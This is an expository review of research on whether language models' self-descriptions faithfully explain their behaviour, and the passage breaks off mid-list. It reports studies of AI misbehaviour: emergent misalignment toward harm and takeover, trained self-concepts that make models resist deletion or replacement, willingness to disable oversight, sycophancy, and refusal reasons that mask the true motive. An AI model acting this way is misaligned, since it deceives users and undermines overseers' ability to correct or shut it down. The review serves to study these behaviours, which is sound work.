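# Whether natural-language self-descriptions faithfully explain language model behaviour

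## What does it mean for a text to explain a model's behaviour?

A natural-language explanation of a language model is a text offered as an account of what the model does. It may be the model's own answer to a question about itself, a description of its character, or an instruction that a computer search selected because it makes a model behave the same way. Such texts appeal largely because anyone can read them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) notes that methods for analysing a model's internal workings require advanced expertise, while an explanation in ordinary language creates a strong impression of transparency.

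An explanation is faithful only if it states what produced the behaviour. A text can help people predict a model's answers and still give the wrong cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that some methods of overseeing AI systems rely on the reasoning that models write down. If that reasoning is systematically unfaithful, deceptive behaviour could go unnoticed.

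### Training, prompts and activations

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers set these weights. During pre-training, they feed the network a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes in predicting what comes next. Post-training then adapts the resulting base model to a particular use. Developers may fine-tune it on selected examples, or apply reinforcement learning, in which outputs receive numerical rewards and the algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely.

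A base model only continues documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how developers can turn one into a rudimentary assistant without further training. The developers give the model a transcript of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. One early prompt of this kind began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. A persona is a character, describable in words, that a model's replies are consistent with. Marks and colleagues argue that a modern AI assistant is largely such a character.

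Companies also give models instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation starts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says on its *System prompts* page that Claude's apps begin every conversation with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. A system prompt changes the model's replies without changing its weights.

While a model processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simple way to find the pattern that goes with a trait such as sycophancy, or insincere flattery. The researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a list of numbers, *v*. During a later run, they steer the model by replacing a layer's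 activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a negative α suppresses the trait. When the researchers added the sycophancy pattern, the model began to flatter its users.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a chat model by reinforcement learning and, to save computing costs, includes a penalty for long answers in the reward. The company tells nobody about the penalty, and no text the model has processed mentions it. After training, the model answers nearly every question in two or three sentences. When a user asks why, the model writes, "I value my reader's time."

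Rewards like this exist. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for one that Arora and Zanette devised. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns

1 − α × f(length),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and f turns length into a number between 0 and 1, according to how far the answer lies above or below the average length of correct answers to the same question. With α at 1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.73, and one that is a standard deviation longer about 0.27. Nothing in the formula stands for a reader. Such pressure can be very effective: with a blunter penalty, which simply cuts off outputs that run too long, NVIDIA's researchers reduced output length by over 70% in *DLER* (2025).

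The model may have written the sentence about the reader's time because many people in its pre-training text explain their brevity that way.

Psychologists raised the same worry about people decades ago. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts their finding that people who had preferred one item over another gave plausible reasons that later investigation showed to be invented. Psychologists call a fluent but baseless account like this a confabulation, and the person giving it need not be lying. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer their reasons from clues in the situation and general beliefs about how decisions work. The paper adds that, according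 to later research, some verbal reports are reliable, depending on what information they draw on and how the researcher obtained them. The model's sentence therefore shouldn't be dismissed merely because it is a self-report.

### Where explanatory texts come from

The model wrote "I value my reader's time" unaided, which makes it a self-description. Other routes lead to other texts about the same behaviour.

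An analyst, or another model, can write an explanation from records of a model's behaviour without asking the model anything about itself. After reading a thousand transcripts, the analyst might write, "Replies rarely exceed three sentences, whatever the question."

A program can also find a text by proposing many candidates, scoring each one against the behaviour and keeping the best. For the short-answer model, the result might be "Write as if you were sending a telegram." *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes scoring scientific hypotheses this way. A proposed rule of planetary motion, for example, loses a point for every case where it fails to yield the planet's position. The paper adds that the text must be simpler than the system it explains, since otherwise it merely restates that system.

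Researchers can also have a model put activations into words, which is called verbalisation. Given activations from halfway through a reply, the model might return "about to finish".

These methods select for different qualities. A search returns the text that scores highest. Post-training pushes a model's own account towards what users find coherent and helpful. An analyst can only describe patterns in the transcripts, which don't contain the length penalty. All four texts fit the behaviour, but none mentions the length penalty.

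### Plausible, predictive, sufficient, faithful

A text is plausible if it convinces people or resembles the reasons a person would give. Plausibility depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation whose technical terms impress a lay reader, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. They also cite evidence that models' explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong. "I value my reader's time" is a very plausible explanation because considerate people do keep things short for that reason.

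A plausible explanation can mislead people who use it to predict a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove straight on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

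A text is predictive if it helps a reader forecast what the model will do on new inputs. Mayne and colleagues measure this by showing a second model one question and the first model's answer, then asking it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score, the normalised simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

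If forecasts are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has added 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 0.3. A negative score means the explanation made forecasts worse. Scores across 18 models ranged from about 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations were informative.

"I value my reader's time" lets a reader correctly predict that the short-answer model's next answer will be short, but someone who has seen its previous ten answers could predict that anyway. For that reader, the sentence may add nothing. Its score would then be near zero after subtracting what the reader could already predict, even though every forecast came true. The same sentence is useful to a reader who has never used the model. A text can also be accurate without being specific to the model it describes. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' accounts of themselves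 described other models about as well.

A text is behaviourally sufficient if putting it in a model's prompt makes the model behave as the text describes. A plug-in test checks this by adding the text to the prompt of a model without the behaviour and measuring what changes. A text can predict behaviour accurately and still fail this test. For example, anyone who has the previous version's replies could use the sentence "Replies are about half as long as the previous version's" to predict the length of the new replies closely. A fresh model with that sentence in its prompt cannot comply, because it has no information about how long the older replies were.

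"I value my reader's time" would probably pass the plug-in test, because an ordinary chat model given the instruction "You value your reader's time" is likely to give shorter answers. The instruction is a cause of the short answers in that chat model, but the penalty caused them in the model under study, which produced the sentence only after it was already giving them. The telegram instruction would also pass, as would "The user pays by the word" or "You are in a hurry". These texts give incompatible reasons for the short answers, and the plug-in test can't distinguish between them, because it measures what a text can do to a model, which doesn't establish what happened in the model under study.

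A text is faithful if it states what produced the behaviour. For the invented model, "Training rewarded shorter answers" is faithful, but it may be less convincing to a user than the line about the reader's time, and it may have little effect when used as a prompt. So a faithful text does not automatically have the other three properties.

Researchers disagree about how closely prediction and faithfulness are related. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs, and they treat a perfect predictive score as perfect faithfulness. This requirement is reasonable, and it catches cases like the swerving car. But meeting it isn't enough to make an explanation faithful, because the short-answer model's sentence could help a newcomer predict its behaviour for reasons unconnected with the penalty.

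Faithfulness cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers judge it by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A common proxy is to delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. Models react to trivial edits such as a missing comma, they can give different answers on repeated runs, and asking for an explanation can alter the answer.

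### A true account and a report from within

A faithful explanation need not come from the model. An engineer who has read the training code could write one. If the company trained its model to output the sentence "A length penalty made me brief", the sentence would be true, but the model would be reciting what it was trained to say.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct, but the model may have learned the phrase in training and repeated it without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore asks that a self-description be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the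 same distinction. They call a self-report "faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour, which is closer to Lindsey's accuracy, and "grounded" when it arises from the process it describes.

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, hold that a causal link of this kind is enough for introspection, provided that it runs from the reported state to an accurate report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this would count a person as introspecting when they report their own temperature after reading a thermometer, which any bystander could do. It requires privileged access, meaning knowledge that an outside observer using the same method would lack. The short-answer model could notice that its earlier replies were short and report this. On the stricter view that would not be introspection,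 though it could still be a useful description.

Grounding can also be partial. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change in wording shifts models' accounts of their internal state while their functional state stays fixed. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering a model's emotional state changed its numerical rating of that state in the expected direction, which suggests the two are connected. However, asking for the rating also changed the state being measured.

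### What "cause" can mean

A model's short answers can have several correct causal explanations, because the training reward shaped the weights, the weights and the prompt together shaped the activations, and the activations produced the words. An explanation may describe any of these steps, and each step requires a different intervention.

Developers can test whether training was the cause by training a second copy without the penalty and comparing answer lengths. They can test the effect of training data in the same way, by varying the data. Anthropic's researchers searched a large set of real conversations for the samples that most strongly activated a trait's pattern. Training on the samples with the strongest sycophancy signal produced a more sycophantic model than training on random samples or on those with the weakest signal. Where retraining is impractical, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus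 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to methods that attribute a behaviour to specific training examples.

Researchers can test what particular weights do by removing them. Atkinson and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights that made a model choose products on behalf of fictitious characters, each with randomly generated preferences that the training text never stated. They then removed the extra weights layer by layer to find where in the network the learned preferences were stored. The study also shows that a model can act on preferences it doesn't describe accurately. At one point in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but only 0.25 with the preferences it stated.

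A prompt is the easiest cause to test, since anyone who controls it can delete a line and ask again. The 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page where the company publishes its instructions to that model, contains the line "Claude keeps responses focused and concise to avoid overwhelming the person." If Claude gave a short answer in the app and explained that it did not want to overwhelm the user, it would be citing a reason that is in its prompt. The model's remark in the invented example is nearly the same but has no such source, so we cannot tell from the wording alone whether an explanation is faithful.

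Even for Claude, the line might have no effect, since the model might be brief without it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the 4.7 prompt added language against long answers. Running 4.7 with and without the line would isolate its effect, whereas comparing 4.6 with 4.7 would not, because the model changed along with the prompt.

"I value my reader's time" is most likely to be true as a description of an internal state during the reply, which is also the hardest link to test. The penalty might have worked by strengthening a disposition from pre-training, such as consideration for busy readers. The sentence would then correctly describe what drives each reply, though it would leave out the role of training. Researchers could test this by finding an activation pattern associated with such consideration, subtracting it while the model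 answers, and checking whether the answers grow longer. If they stay short, the strongest argument for the explanation fails.

Adding the pattern and getting shorter answers would show that the consideration can cause brevity, the same result as the plug-in test but with activations instead of words. Subtracting the pattern would test whether the model's ordinary brevity depends on it. However, Anthropic found that steering against an unwanted trait after training reversed the trait but also made the model less capable, and a generally impaired model might write longer answers for unrelated reasons. Researchers would want to subtract other patterns of similar strength for comparison.

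### General properties and counterfactual descriptions

Self-descriptions also differ in what they commit the model to. Pres and colleagues separate descriptions of general properties, which sum up many cases, from counterfactual ones, which compare two minimally different cases and account for the difference. "I am harmless" describes a property. "I would refuse this request but not that one" is counterfactual. Either form can concern the model's mechanisms, its behaviour, its uncertainty or its weights. Applied to the short-answer model, the scheme looks like this:

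| Subject | General property | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | "This pattern is active when a reply is about to end." | "With activations from a longer reply patched in, this answer would have continued." |
| Behaviour | "I give short answers." | "I would shorten this answer for a busy reader but not for a patient one." |
| Uncertainty | "I am right on about 70% of maths questions." | "I am more confident in this answer than in that one." |
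| Weights | "My training made my answers shorter." | "Training on this set of examples rather than that one would have shortened them further." |

Counterfactual descriptions are easier to show false. The property "I give short answers" fits both the penalty and a concern for the reader's time. These explanations predict different behaviour when a user writes, "I have the whole afternoon, so please go into detail," or when the reader is a computer program, which can't have its time wasted. A model that valued its reader's time should write at length for the patient user. If it still stops after three sentences, the reader's-time explanation has failed the test. A long answer would be weaker evidence in its favour, since the model might simply have learned to follow requests for detail.

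Pres and colleagues propose to train models on such comparisons, with a score of 0 when a description is consistent with the behaviour and −1 when it is not. The score rewards different things in different rows of the table. For mechanisms, the comparison can include activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another. In their example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and the test is whether activations from the same sentence about Rome change the answer to "Italy". A model that correctly predicts the effect of such a swap has described a cause. For behaviour, the score measures only whether the description matches what the model does, and Pres and colleagues caution that such a match does not guarantee transparency or honesty.

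Training can also make a description and a model's behaviour agree by changing either one, and Pres and colleagues discuss both approaches. The company could train its model to write long answers for patient readers and short ones for busy readers, until "I value my reader's time" predicted its behaviour well. The sentence would then be a better guide to the new model, but it would still be just as wrong about why the old model's answers were short.

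## Why might a persona text capture what drives a model?

The short-answer model's remark about its reader's time could be roughly right if training had strengthened a considerate character that the model already knew. There is a general argument for expecting some persona text to be right in this way:

1. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters.
2. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant.
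3. The model's behaviour follows from the Assistant's traits.
4. Words can specify a character.
5. Therefore, some text specifies the model's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues defend a version of the first three steps under the name "persona selection model". They credit the idea to earlier writers and offer it as a working theory. Even if every step holds, it follows only that a suitable text exists. The model might not produce that text when asked, and a search might not find it.

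### Learning characters

A base model learns about characters because doing so helps it predict text. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what each character knows and wants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a persona requires consistent values but not identical behaviour. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

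*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides experimental evidence that base models organise what they learn by character. The researchers trained a base model on short stories in which helpful people started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive people started talking about crows, or the other way round. They then used sample dialogues to make the model play a helpful or a dismissive character. Each character tended to show the habit of the people it resembled, which would be surprising if the model had learned only that certain words follow "don't".

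### Selecting the Assistant

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a process of updating on evidence. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example strengthens those that predicted it. In the notation of probability, for a character *c*, a prompt *x* and a reply *y*,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c).

A character's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that such a character would give that reply.

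This would account for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training strengthens malicious characters. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, broad misalignment does not appear, presumably because the model is then only doing what it was asked. In a similar case, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century.

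The theory's prediction depends heavily on the probabilities, as some invented numbers show. If careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, and a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely to add a given security hole, one training example raises the malicious character's share from 1% to about 17%, and a second raises it to about 80%. If both kinds of programmer were equally likely to add the hole, the share would stay at 1%. Nobody measured these ratios before the experiments, so if the model had remained harmless, a defender of the theory could have said that most insecure code is written by careless people. The bird names are harder to explain away, since few modern writers use them, but successful predictions would be better evidence than explanations given afterwards.

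Marks and colleagues expect post-training to leave a range of possible Assistants rather than select one character, and the conversation can shift the balance between them. A prompt filled with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests can make it obey the next one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that developers assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result may have values nobody intended.

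Another result from *Story Imprinting* may conflict with the theory. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write 6,000 stories on request. In 100 of them, a helpful human character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. In the training data, the Assistant just wrote the stories it was asked for, so according to the theory, the examples should mainly have been evidence that it was an obliging storyteller. Instead, it took on a trait of the characters in the stories.

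The Assistant seems to adopt habits more readily from characters that resemble it. When the researchers contrasted helpful characters with dismissive ones, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. This supports the idea that models represent the Assistant as a kind of person, but its traits need not come from examples of its own behaviour.

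### How much of the behaviour comes from the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent, nicknamed a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. A perfect description of the Assistant would then predict the system's behaviour only while the network kept playing that role. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals, and any goal-directed behaviour comes from the simulated characters.

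In an intermediate case, post-training could create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switched, Bob would be sincere, and so would Alice on every other topic. The switch would make the system deceptive, but accurate descriptions of both characters would omit it.

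The evidence doesn't settle whether a persona text captures what drives a model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook. Marks and colleagues count this against the strongest shoggoth view, in which a hidden agent with stable goals lies behind the persona, because such an agent might be expected to show its goals outside conversations too.

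Another of their experiments, however, suggests that the model is not a neutral simulator. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the model's task. Heads meant working out a dice probability, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. When asked to continue the user's words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. A neutral simulator's prediction of the user's coin flip should not depend on which task the model prefers.

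Defenders of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. Those who believe in a shoggoth can say that the network has acquired the same preferences as the Assistant. In *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas favours the idea that the simulator powers the Assistant but the Assistant also has some power over the simulator. Dumas recalls related cases in stories by base models, where a character produces a magic book, declares that its contents will influence the plot, and writes in it. The words do influence the plot, because they become part of the text the model is continuing. A model's remark about itself can affect the rest of a conversation in the same way, even if the remark was false when written.

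Characters plausibly explain most of the behaviour for now. Nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which a helpful person could have written the Assistant's part, and adapting a learned character is an easy way to fit them. But networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by reinforcement learning with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character. More post-training could therefore weaken the theory. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues predicts that reinforcement learning will distort the Assistant until the distinction between character and network breaks down. Anthropic writes in its shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, that it is confident the theory describes an important part of current behaviour, but less sure how complete it is or how long it will hold.

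A persona text is a better guide to what a model attempts than to how well it succeeds, because some behaviour fits no sensible character. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then said yes and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too. They may well be right, but a reader still could not have predicted these answers from a description of a knowledgeable, honest assistant.

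### Putting the character into words

Descriptions of character vary in how specifically they determine behaviour. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gave models personas and placed them in games with different storylines. The researchers counted each persona's "behavioural anchors", the features of its behaviour that differed from the average in the same direction in every storyline. In one model, a persona that "prefers learning through conversation" had six anchors, because the phrase corresponds directly to choosing to talk. A persona given to "high-level thinking" had none, because no particular action corresponds to it.

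Across 30 pairings of model and persona, the number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in how well a persona persisted when the story changed. Some of that relationship may arise because both measures depend on consistent behaviour. Still, the examples give reason for caution about texts made up of abstract virtues, since two readers can agree that a model is "thoughtful" and expect different behaviour from it.

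Writers may also overlook traits that matter. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a helper's body language implied that they liked or disliked spreadsheets, although the helper never said so and always gave good advice. An analyst who read only the characters' dialogue would have missed this preference, but it affected the Assistant's choices after training on the stories. The Assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time when the helper had liked spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% when the helper had disliked them.

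The researchers then gave otherwise identical characters sweatshirts and cups from different universities. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, and the habits of characters linked to other universities 21.7% of the time. The researchers infer that the model represents the Assistant as resembling people from elite universities. Few people would think to include this in a description of the Assistant. A description could state either trait, but somebody would have to discover the trait first.

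### Training on character documents

Text is plainly a cause of a model's behaviour when developers write a description of the character they want and train the model on it. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces this practice at Anthropic. The company's 2022 constitution was a list of principles that a model used to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers was better. The results became training data. Later, to train character traits, the model also wrote questions relevant to each trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they expressed the trait.

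In late 2025, Claude models began to mention a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. A researcher extracted long passages of it from a model, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training. So the models had correctly reported a text that helped shape them. Marks and colleagues even say that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's current document of this kind, plays a role in "constituting Claude".

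Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change how it behaves, even without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

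A reader of the document may still not know what drives the model. A passage may have failed to change the model's behaviour, or it may describe something the model would have done anyway. A model that can recite a passage remembers it, but the passage may have no effect on anything else the model does. Other training may also push the model away from what the document describes. Lambert recalls that in April 2025 an update tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that the company had not caught the problem in testing beforehand.

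The document's purpose also matters. Lambert contrasts Anthropic's 2022 constitution, which was used in training, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the behaviour the company intends. Departures from a specification are easier to spot, but the specification may not have caused the model's behaviour. Lambert adds that outsiders can't tell how hard a company tries to follow its specification, however good the specification is.

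Researchers can at least measure which traits training changed. In *Open Character Training*, which Lambert co-wrote, they told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which. A second model judged which trait each of 25,000 answers expressed, and the researchers used these judgments to give each of about 150 traits a chess-style rating. They then compared ratings from before and after training to see which traits had grown stronger or weaker.

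The project also showed what a character document can leave out. The researchers trained versions of one model to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic, then asked each where to buy steroids. The original model had refused, and every version also refused, each in its own style. The new character explains the jokes or the gentle tone, but the refusal most likely comes from the model's earlier training. Developers would have to train another copy without a given passage of the document to learn what that passage contributed.

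### Changing what a model says it is

Experiments can isolate the effect of a self-description more cleanly than studies of a long constitution can. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were the running process, the whole model family, a goal, or a set of preferences. Each description included conditions for survival, so the weights version learned that it would end when no copy of its weights existed.

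The researchers wrote 100 questions about identity. Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each one 11 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the answers, which gave 1,200 short dialogues for each self-conception. Opus 5 checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, intention, value judgement or claim of consciousness. The researchers trained five openly available models on these sets, which produced 25 variants. They then asked the variants to approve or reject proposals to end one thing, such as the weights or the process, when the alternative served the task equally well.

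Each kind of variant became more likely to reject losing whatever it had learned to describe as itself. The table's other columns come from scenarios about an identical copy running elsewhere, a replacement for the current system, and a proposal to make an extra copy.

| Self-conception | Change in rejecting its own end (percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself |
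|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |

In 14 of the 20 combinations where the proposal threatened something other than the variant's supposed self, the model resisted less than before training, so a general increase in resistance does not explain the results. The process variants, another useful control, were trained on text that ruled out being in two places at once, and they rejected even an identical replacement.

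The effect also appeared when the models chose how to build a successor. The original models chose to have it follow the human operator in 96% of responses, while variants that identified with a family, a goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation in 43% to 48%.

The decisions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and each variant was trained only once, so the results don't show that a model would act to protect itself. Some baselines also rest on few usable answers. Before training, one of the five models gave a usable answer to the question about deleting its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts. But 72 of the 75 comparisons between a variant's supposed self and the original model went in the predicted direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

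The five self-descriptions contradict one another, and nothing about how the models run made one of them right, yet each pushed decisions its own way. A self-description can therefore influence behaviour without being accurate. After training, the weights variants favour keeping their weights, so "I protect my weights" is a fair summary of their choices, but this doesn't establish that the model is its weights. The description is also only part of the cause. The dialogues never said that ending is bad, so the models probably got that attitude from pre-training text, in which people usually resist their own end.

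Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model in a narrower ability, recognising its own writing. They showed it 2,000 pairs of news article summaries, each with one summary of its own and one by Claude, and trained it to pick its own. They stated that the model could succeed without real self-knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions.

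Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art made it misaligned. Its average score across four tests, which included willingness to disable oversight or frame a colleague, rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Self-recognition training then brought the score close to its original level, but so did all three comparison treatments, with final scores between 0.05 and 0.08. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that restoring the model's sense of itself reduced the misalignment.

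Giving the treatment beforehand produced a clearer difference. On GPT-4.1, only self-recognition training reduced the later damage on all four tests. It was also the most consistent treatment across the study's three models, though not always the best. On one model, training first on correct financial or medical advice made later training on risky financial advice more harmful.

Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs of summaries with randomly assigned answers, and misalignment increased in both models they could test. They take this as evidence that a disturbed identity contributes to misalignment. But their comparison treatments all used correct answers, so training on random answers of any kind might have caused the increase. A fairer control would use random answers to questions unrelated to identity.

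When the researchers asked "Who are you?" 100 times, the original models gave one or two kinds of answer. Most of the misaligned models gave many kinds and often failed to name their developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. Its answers stayed largely consistent and correct, even though its ability to recognise its own summaries had dropped to near chance. The answers were disrupted only when the researchers told it to reply as a Python string.

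## Do models' accounts of themselves predict what they do?

Even if some text describes a model's character well, the model may not produce it when asked. Researchers can test this by comparing what a model says it prefers or would do with what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a stated preference as the principle a model claims to follow, and a revealed preference as the principle that governs its choices in specific situations.

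### Stated and revealed preferences

Models' stated preferences can closely match the advice they give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five leading models which they preferred in every possible pair of 72 donation recipients, then used the answers to build a ranking for each model. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the model which of two recipients to give money to. The rank correlation between the models' preferences and their advice was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means that two orderings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

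These correlations are high partly because the questions are so similar. The model answers both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" by picking one of two names. Slama and colleagues also tested a behaviour less closely related to the original question, accuracy on a reading quiz. They told the models that each correct answer would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training for helpfulness may outweigh the preferences, or that the preferences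 may be shallow associations that affect little beyond rankings.

The models' reasons for refusing were less reliable than their rankings. All five models refused to give donation advice more often for recipients they ranked low. Three of them explained 96–99% of their refusals about well-liked recipients by saying that the choice was personal. For the least-liked quarter of recipients, they gave that reason only 51–61% of the time and more often said that they had to stay neutral. During the quiz, some refusals cited a rule against cheating when the overall pattern suggested dislike of the recipient. Anyone relying on these reasons would wrongly predict that the model treats all recipients alike.

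Other experiments have found wider gaps. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as different policies. The ranking predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' other behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies three social dilemmas, games that set a player's own payoff against the common good. Models with no assigned persona expressed more concern for others and the environment than their moves in the games showed.

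The size of the gap also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then looked at which values the models favoured in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the rankings. But when models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

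So neither 0.2 nor 0.7 should be treated as the true figure for Llama. The higher one covers only the comparisons where the model had a definite view. Where it has none, forcing it to choose creates a preference that it then appears to violate. *Alignment Revisited* had to leave Claude out of its comparison because Claude was so consistently neutral that it had no stated preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its own ranking of the values by putting that ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and Claude models' choices moved further from their rankings.

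### Is the description about this particular model?

A model's description of itself can be accurate without being specific to that model. If all chat models abandon correct answers more easily in philosophy than in arithmetic, a model could learn this from text about chatbots and truthfully report it about itself. The donation experiment does not rule this out, because if the five models favour the same recipients, one model's ranking might predict another's advice equally well.

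In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar set out to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI. They used nine evaluations, which measured:

- accuracy on exam questions
- giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer
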